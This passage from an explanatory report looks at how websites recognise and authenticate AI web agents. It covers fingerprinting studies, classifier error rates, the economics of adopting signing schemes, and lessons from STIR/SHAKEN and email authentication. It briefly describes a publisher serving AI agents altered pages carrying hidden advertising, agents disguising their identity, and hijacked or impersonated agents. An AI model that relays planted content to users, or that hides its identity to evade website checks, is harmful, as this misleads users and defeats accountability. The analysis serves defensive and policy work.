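Altered content was much rarer. Most changes also affected the unknown bot, and only 0.3 to 1.7% of sites appeared to alter pages specifically for AI names. The clearest case was a major news publisher that gave AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text, while browsers and Googlebot received the normal page. An agent could have passed the advertising on to a user who could not have known that the publisher's human readers never saw it.

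The study covered one week and used networks in Australia. It also left out login and shopping-basket pages, so it can't show whether a hotel would quote a declared agent a higher price.

### Recognising an agent from its traces

Amazon identified Comet in August 2025 even though the browser called itself Chrome. Several research groups have since studied how well websites can recognise undeclared agents from a fingerprint, a combination of technical and behavioural traits that distinguishes one kind of software from another. This research includes the studies by Kang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, as well as *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) and *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026). All four groups built their own test websites or tasks, so they knew what each visitor was.

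| Study | Visitors | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Six agent systems, people and three traditional crawlers | Timing, connection data, request headers and behaviour | 100% accuracy with all the evidence |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Twelve tools, including six AI agents, and the researchers' own computers | Network data, request headers and browser settings | All six agents distinguishable from people and from one another |
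| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents, with 1,000 trials each, and 56 students | 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features | All seven agents detected; Cloudflare's bot detection caught one |
| Xu and Li | Three agent set-ups, six bots and 12 people | 40 features of requests and behaviour | 95.8% average accuracy |

The first clues to a program's identity come when it opens an encrypted connection. It lists the encryption methods it supports, and both the list and its order depend on the software. The request headers it then sends may not match the browser it claims to be. Kang and colleagues found such mismatches in AutoGen and Browser Use, two open-source agent frameworks.

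Later clues come from behaviour on the page. Kang and colleagues designed five tasks to bring out differences in behaviour. One task was to find a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel. Claude and Gemini sent almost identical network data but used the mouse and keyboard differently. Wang and colleagues, whose tasks included booking a flight, saw agents paste text instead of typing it, jump to a button without moving the mouse across the page, or scroll in sudden bursts.

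These traits come mainly from the software around the model. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the classifier could tell apart the frameworks AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern even though all three used the same OpenAI model. An operator that switched models but kept the framework might therefore leave much the same fingerprint, while an update to the framework could change it.

The studies differ on how much a website can learn about an agent without watching its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found browser features of limited use because several agents shared the same ones. Fayolle and colleagues distinguished all the agents they tested without behavioural evidence, but they also used IP addresses and connection data, and tested a different set of products. An agent in the user's own browser is probably the hardest to recognise without behavioural evidence, because it shares the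 user's connection and computer.

Between January and May 2026, Fayolle and colleagues ran nine honeypot servers (websites set up to observe bots) with different defences. Some agents got past every defence tested. But attempts at disguise often made agents easier to recognise, because they gave the agents unusual traits.

### From a test site to the open web

A website may have to decide about a visitor before it has seen much evidence. After three requests, the classifier built by Kang and colleagues had an F1 score above 60%. This score combines precision, the share of visits assigned to a category that really belong to it, with recall, the share of that category's visits that the classifier finds:

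F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If both were 60%, four out of ten visits that the classifier attributed to Claude would have come from someone or something else. That might justify an extra check, but not refusing a booking or accusing an operator.

A classifier with a perfect test score can still make many mistakes on a busy website. If it makes no errors on n independent human visits, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 visits, the limit is 1%. A site with a million human visitors a day could then mistake up to 10,000 of them for agents. The limit is higher when the same few people visit repeatedly, as they did in the study by Wang and colleagues. A sample of 56 students may also include few people who paste text from a password manager or navigate without a mouse.

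New products are also a problem, because a classifier trained to recognize only six agents, crawlers and people may assign a seventh agent to whichever category it resembles most. Wang and colleagues fixed the versions of the two open-source frameworks they tested, while real operators update theirs constantly. The researchers acknowledge that their results cover a limited range of agents and tasks, and that future agents may behave more like people.

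Someone could also imitate another agent's traits to shift the blame. Xu and Li point out that scripts can use agent frameworks to pose as agents, so a fingerprint from Browser Use doesn't prove that a language model took part. Nor does an authenticated identity, because a script can use that too. Xu and Li tested challenges meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a simple script. Eight models answered 96.5% of them correctly, but a correct answer shows only that some model took part.

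Keeping a classifier accurate requires a lot of varied, recent traffic. Xu and Li observe that this gives an advantage to companies that see much of the web's traffic. Small websites would probably have to buy the service from a company such as Cloudflare.

### A fingerprint names a product

If the Lisbon sub-agent did not identify itself, the hotel might be able to detect with a good classifier that it used the Browser Use framework. Anyone can download that framework, so the result would not identify the travel company. Two copies of the same version could leave the same fingerprint, even if one acted for the traveller and the other for a thief. The hotel would have to combine the fingerprint with other evidence.

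| Evidence | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The product, if the classifier knows it | The operator, the user and the instance |
| Internet address | A cloud company or home internet provider | Which of its customers sent the request |
| Customer account or card | The account holder or cardholder | Whether that person, an agent or a thief placed the order |

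Amazon has more information than the hotel, because Comet's users log in to their own accounts. Amazon can see whose account was used for a purchase, and a fingerprint that points to Comet also points to Perplexity, the only company that makes it. But a person and an agent can take turns in the same browser during one visit, so Amazon might recognise Comet correctly and still not know which of them placed the order.

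In the Lisbon dispute, the traveller can tell the hotel which assistant they used. A fraud victim usually has nobody to tell them this, so an investigator would have to ask the cloud company or internet provider which customer was using the address at the time. A careful criminal may have given that company a false name.

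## What decides whether these schemes gain enough coverage

Criminals have good reason to leave their agents unidentified, so a scheme's coverage depends on honest operators. In the earlier booking-site example, an unsigned request became as likely to be abusive as legitimate only when about 95% of legitimate requests were signed. No single party can bring about that level of coverage, because each operator decides for itself whether signing is worthwhile, and each website decides for itself whether refusing unsigned requests is.

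The table compares those costs and gains across the schemes. It includes STIR/SHAKEN, which American phone companies use to sign caller IDs, because a law required the whole industry to take part.

| Scheme | Who must act | How many | Who pays | Who benefits | Who can refuse those outside it | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Certificate authorities and log operators | Few authorities; seven or eight log operators per browser | Authorities, log operators and browser makers | Site owners and visitors | Browser makers | Users who switch browsers |
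| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Owners of domains that send mail | Millions | Domain owners | Mostly people who receive mail | Mailbox providers | Complaints about lost mail |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Phone companies | About 11,000 | Phone companies | People who receive calls | Phone companies further along the route | Paid traffic and some genuine calls |
| Web Bot Auth | Agent operators, and websites or their networks | Unknown number of operators; a few large networks | Operators and networks | Operators whose agents get in; websites | Websites and content delivery networks | Sales, and people mistaken for bots |
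| Agent payments | Card networks, banks, shops and operators | Few card networks; many of the rest | All four | Whoever the evidence favours in a dispute | Card networks, banks and shops | Sales and fees |
| Domain-based registries | Operators, and services that check | Thousands of agents in the Agent Name Service | Operators and services | Services that meet unfamiliar agents; sellers of names and certificates | Each service or gateway | Customers whose agents have not registered |
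| China's national system | State bodies, people who link agents, and services | No published count | State bodies and services | Services, fraud victims and the authorities | Services | Customers who have not linked an agent |
| Linked action logs | Every operator and service in a delegation chain | Several per task | Each party, for its own records | Whoever disputes an action | Business customers, by contract | A supplier |

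Certificate Transparency spread under unusually good conditions. A fairly small number of certificate authorities could log certificates for most of the web, and Google could make Chrome reject unlogged certificates, which mattered because nearly every site needed to work in Chrome. Stark and colleagues also credit each browser maker's freedom to decide how to enforce the rules. Email authentication, by contrast, mostly protects people other than the domain owners who set it up.

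An agent operator benefits directly if signing gets its agent into more websites, so Web Bot Auth starts with a better incentive for adoption than DMARC did. Action logs have a worse one, because an operator that keeps honest records pays to create evidence that others may use against it.

### Waiting for others to go first

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model why a useful security technology may never get started. Let x be the share of users who have adopted it, B(x) the benefit to each adopter at that share, and c the cost of adopting. A user adopts once

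B(x) > c

If the benefit to the earliest adopters is less than the cost of adopting, c, everybody waits, even when everyone would be better off adopting together. The tipping point is the share of adopters at which the benefit exceeds c. Above it, adoption continues without outside help.

The position of the tipping point depends on how the benefit grows. Suppose that full adoption is worth 1 to each user and that joining costs 0.4. If the benefit rises in proportion to the number of adopters, the tipping point is 40%. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens:

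B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = exp(M) − 1

Here M is the benefit at full adoption. With the same values, the tipping point falls to 29%. A curve like this could describe the benefit of signing for agents if the largest shops and booking sites reward signatures first, because an operator would then get much of the benefit from relatively few services.

A relying party that rejects unsigned messages loses contact with every honest sender who doesn't sign, but one that accepts them gives up the main benefit of authentication. It could avoid this choice if it knew which senders sign all their messages. Ozment and Schechter suggested that domains announce this in a secured version of the domain name system. DMARC later let domain owners make a similar announcement, though it doesn't require the secured version.

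Such an announcement helps only when the sender has to give a name. Every email has a From line, so the receiving server can look up the named sender's record. An agent can visit the Lisbon hotel's website without naming anyone, so the hotel has no record to look up.

Ozment and Schechter describe six ways to get past the tipping point:

- require everyone to adopt;
- require some users to adopt, and rely on the rest to follow;
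- bundle the technology with something that is useful immediately;
- start inside an organisation that benefits even if nobody else joins;
- have a group agree to adopt together;
- subsidise the cost.

None of these is certain to work. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and it became common among merchants and banks, but too few other sites followed for adoption to spread on its own. By 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 server certificates, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone.

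Starting with use inside organisations has had mixed results too. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and the machines then became useful for reaching other companies. Companies also adopted IPsec, a standard for protecting internet traffic, to give staff remote access to their networks, but this did little to spread IPsec further because it didn't benefit outsiders. Agent logs could have the same problem as IPsec. A company can learn a lot from private records of its own agents, but if it labels tasks with internal numbers, those records will be hard to match with a hotel's.

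Two documents from the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical direction of internet standards, give similar advice to protocol designers. RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (2008), concludes that a protocol is most likely to succeed when the people who must deploy it gain the most from it. It also favours designs that help early adopters before everyone else has joined. RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (2017), recommends a written plan that explains each party's incentives, sets out phases, defines how to measure success and prepares for failure. Google followed much of this pattern when it enforced Certificate Transparency in stages.

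### When signing pays

For an agent operator, the basic model needs one more term, because signing also makes an agent easier to block. Suppose an operator signs when

v × b > c + e

where v is the share of services that reward signing, b is the benefit if all of them did, c is the cost of signing, and e is the loss from being recognised and blocked. With invented values of b = 10, c = 1 and e = 3, the operator signs once more than 40% of services reward it. Changing the values shows which costs matter most.

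| Situation | b | c | e | Share of services that must reward signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 1 | 3 | More than 40% |
| Signing becomes free | 10 | 0 | 3 | More than 30% |
| No service blocks recognised agents | 10 | 1 | 0 | More than 10% |
| Losses from blocking double | 10 | 1 | 6 | More than 70% |
| Losses from blocking triple | 10 | 1 | 9 | Signing never pays |

In this example, free signing software would lower the threshold by only 10 percentage points, while ending blocking would lower it by 30. Developers of signing tools can reduce c but have little control over e.

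One large network can change the result by itself. Suppose 15% of services reward signing, and a content delivery network serves another 30% that don't. If the network starts rewarding signatures for all of those services, v rises from 15% to 45% and passes the threshold.

The network could also be why e is high. Suppose it blocks declared agents by default, and this accounts for the entire loss of 3. The operator's total cost of signing is then 4 and the benefit is only 1.5, so it doesn't sign. If the network instead admits and rewards signed agents, the benefit rises to 4.5 and the cost falls to 1, so it signs. One company's policy can therefore determine whether signing is worthwhile, even for operators that have never dealt with that company directly.

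Chen and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for differences in software and network, giving an AI agent's name instead of Chrome's raised the chance of refusal by 8.3 to 18.1 percentage points. If an operator loses as much from a refusal as it gains from a welcome, this would put e roughly between 0.8 and 1.8 on the scale above, and the threshold between 18% and 28%. This conversion is crude and probably overstates the loss for operators who can prove their names, since websites admitted most requests from Anthropic's genuine fetcher.

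Default rules also differ between networks. Sites behind Akamai refused an unknown bot 32% of the time, compared with 0.9% for sites behind Cloudflare. For software calling itself ChatGPT-User, the refusal rates were 45% at Akamai and 27% at Cloudflare. For an operator with an unfamiliar name, e may depend heavily on which network serves the sites its agent visits.

Abusers can have a lower threshold than honest operators. A spammer who plans to discard a domain after a week loses little when websites block it. If that reduces e to 0.5, signing is worthwhile once 15% of services reward it, while an honest operator with an e of 3 needs a much larger share. A reward for any valid signature could therefore attract abusers first. Networks can limit this by making the reward depend on a domain's history, but that also makes signing less useful to honest newcomers.

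### Five ways partial adoption fails

The failures in the older systems fall into five types, and each has a counterpart among agents.

| Failure | Earlier example | Example with agents | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence that means nothing | Many genuine websites once had no proof of logging | An unsigned visitor may be an honest agent or a person | Higher coverage, and a way to know who ought to sign |
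| Checks without consequences | DMARC policies of "none" | A website verifies a signature and ignores the result | A reward for passing or a penalty for failing |
| Identity lost at an intermediary | A mailing list breaks the author's signature | A reservation service forwards a booking under its own API key | Identifiers that survive each hop |
| Records nobody reads | Logged certificates for 1.1.1.1 went unreported for months | Nobody compares the agent's log with the traveller's instruction | Records sent to someone who can spot a mistake |
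| Signatures on bad conduct | Spam that passes DMARC | A hijacked agent signs a harmful request | Reputation, limits on authority and penalties |

Higher coverage directly solves only the problem of interpreting a missing signature. A scheme could cover every agent request on the web and still lose identities inside older booking systems, or produce logs that nobody reads. More coverage can make unread logs a bigger problem, because useful entries become harder to find among routine ones.

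The failures also affect blocking and investigation differently. An investigator can at least use the signature on a harmful request as a lead, but may have no way to reach the operator if the identity was lost at an intermediary.

### A law that required signed phone calls

Since many of these failures come from weak incentives, a government might simply require everyone to sign. STIR/SHAKEN, a system for authenticating caller ID, is a good test of this idea. Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019 to combat illegal automated calls. According to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026), the act called for "the speedy implementation" of caller-ID authentication. American phone companies had until 30 June 2021 to deploy the system on their internet-based networks, though some got extensions, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026)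 by their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

The company that puts a call on the network adds a signed token. The token contains the caller's number and one of three attestation levels:

- A means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the right to use the number.
- C means that it is passing on a call that came from elsewhere.

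The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result to block the call or label it suspicious. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), 11 approved authorities issue the certificates. Phone companies must also file their business details in a public database, and other companies may accept calls directly only from those listed. The system had a legal deadline, a manageable number of participants and a way to exclude companies.

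More than five years after the deadline, 54.8% of calls arrive with a signature, the highest share TransNexus has recorded, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) shows that the share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025 and was still only 42.3% in April 2026. TransNexus sells call-signing software and counts calls its customers receive from other companies, so the national share may differ.

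Old telephone lines account for much of the gap. The signature can travel only over internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older line anywhere along its route arrives without one, even if the first company signed it. Business groups have told the FCC that some companies deliberately send scam calls over older lines to remove the signature. Smaller companies also have less money to replace equipment, and Seth Walton of the call-analysis company TNS says in GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* that they face "a fundamentally different financial calculus".

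The FCC proposed in 2025 that companies either move entirely to internet-based networks or adopt a way to authenticate calls on older ones. National Law Review's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reports that several industry groups objected to mandatory methods for older lines and wanted the FCC to help companies replace those lines. In May 2026, the FCC was still only proposing to ban companies from choosing an older route when a newer one was available. It also proposed requiring them to block unsigned calls that arrive over internet-based connections, with exceptions for emergency services. At the time, the law required companies to sign calls but did not generally require anyone to refuse unsigned ones.

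The signatures do carry some information. In August 2026, TransNexus identified 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-level calls. But A-level calls are much more common, so they still accounted for about four in ten robocalls with a known level. The ten signing companies with the highest robocall rates gave 71% of their calls an A, down from 89.4% eleven months earlier, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

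The company that assigns a call's attestation level has a reason to set it high, because its customers want their calls answered. In a comment quoted by the FCC, the caller-identity company Numeracle said that phone companies earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". The technical standard also lets each company decide what proves a customer's right to use a number. Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to calls with false numbers, relying on little more than its customer's general promise to use only legitimate ones.

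Signing has helped investigators more than it has helped the people who receive calls. The phone company ZipDX told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces of suspected illegal calls. It also found that 25 companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. But identifying one provider, SK Teleco, did not stop its scam calls. The National Consumer Law Center described how other companies, which could have cut the provider off, kept carrying its calls after repeated traces had identified it.

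The law probably raised the share of signed calls, though nobody can know what would have happened without it, but it was not enough on its own. The US order to federal agencies on DMARC worked faster, but it covered only about 440 domains under a single government. A law on agents would be more like the telephone law because it would involve thousands of companies, old intermediate systems and many participants abroad. It would have to specify what services do with unsigned requests and who pays to upgrade systems that cannot pass on an agent's identity.

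### Where agents differ from certificates and email

Every public website needs a certificate from one of a fairly small number of authorities, but an agent needs no such permission. Anyone can download a model and an agent framework, run them on a home computer and start sending requests. Even if every large company signed its agents' requests, no fixed group of issuers could guarantee that all agents were covered.

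Copying agents makes it harder for a scheme to gain coverage. A certificate can remain valid for months, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in a minute and delete them when they finish, so a scheme that names each copy could create an enormous number of records.

Certificates are also public, so strangers can help find bad ones, but most records of agents' work have to stay private.

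Email is a closer comparison because it has many senders, private contents and intermediaries that alter messages. But every legitimate mail server can authenticate its messages, so a mailbox provider can eventually require all of them to do so. Websites also receive requests from people, whose browsers don't sign requests in this way. Even if every agent signed, a site that refused unsigned requests would shut out its human visitors.

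A website can therefore demand a signature only where it knows the visitor is an agent, or where everyone has to identify themselves anyway. The Lisbon hotel could require signatures on a booking service built for agents, and it could require any customer, human or software, to log in or confirm a payment. On its ordinary pages, it would need to detect undeclared agents reliably before it could penalise them for not signing.

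Coverage could rise quickly among the largest agent operators, even if it remains low among small ones, because agents have some advantages over email and certificates. Many large operators can add signatures in software they already control, without waiting for millions of customers to change a setting. They can also update that software within days, whereas Google had to wait for old certificates to expire.

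### Who could refuse unidentified agents?

Content delivery networks have the widest reach over website visits. Cloudflare alone served half of the less popular sites that Chen and colleagues tested, and one change to a network's default rule can affect thousands of customers. The networks also have a motive because they sell protection against bots. But if a network blocks too much traffic, its customers lose sales and may leave.

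A network can reduce this risk by rewarding agents that sign before it penalises those that don't. It could first let signed agents skip the usual puzzles, then require signatures on services meant only for agents, but not on ordinary pages. This approach would resemble Chrome's group-by-group enforcement. It would also give the network more influence over which operators succeed, a gatekeeping problem that critics of Web Bot Auth have raised.

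Payment networks see fewer of an agent's actions, but these include the ones that cost money. They also have a stronger motive to attribute them than most intermediaries do, since fraud and disputes make their cards less attractive to banks and shops. They can change how merchants behave, as they did by requiring HTTPS.

Card networks can also spread the costs of adoption. Ozment and Schechter note that some adopters may lose money even when the group gains, and that compensating them is difficult when the gains are spread over many people. A card network could compensate them through its fees and its rules on who bears a disputed loss. For example, it could protect a shop from some losses if the agent paid with a token linked to its operator and the customer's consent. Shops would then have a reason to ask for tokens, and operators to provide them. This would not affect agents that scrape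 websites or break into computers without paying for anything.

Model providers, the companies that run models for other businesses' agents, know which account sent each request to the model. They could require every operator to identify itself and use a separate key for each agent. They have a reason to do this if the public or the courts blame them for misuse, but a customer who dislikes the rules can move to a competitor or download an open model. A provider also may not see what an agent sends to a hotel's website, because the operator's own software often makes that request. Its records may therefore be more useful to an investigator than to a website deciding whether to accept a booking.

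Cloud hosts could raise coverage with little effort from their customers by automatically signing requests from the agents they run, much as certificate authorities embed SCTs. The risk is that all of a host's customers share one identity, as they do with Amazon's single key for Bedrock AgentCore. For the equivalent problem in telephony, the FCC lets a phone company hire another firm to sign its calls, but the calls must carry the phone company's own certificate, and the phone company must choose the attestation level itself. A cloud host could likewise do the technical work while each operator kept its own key and remained accountable for it.

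Hosts have a weaker motive to turn customers away. Like phone companies, they earn more when customers use more, and most of the harm is done to other people's websites. They also have no control over agents that run outside their data centres. If an agent in the traveller's own browser made the Lisbon booking, the request could reach the hotel without passing through a cloud host.
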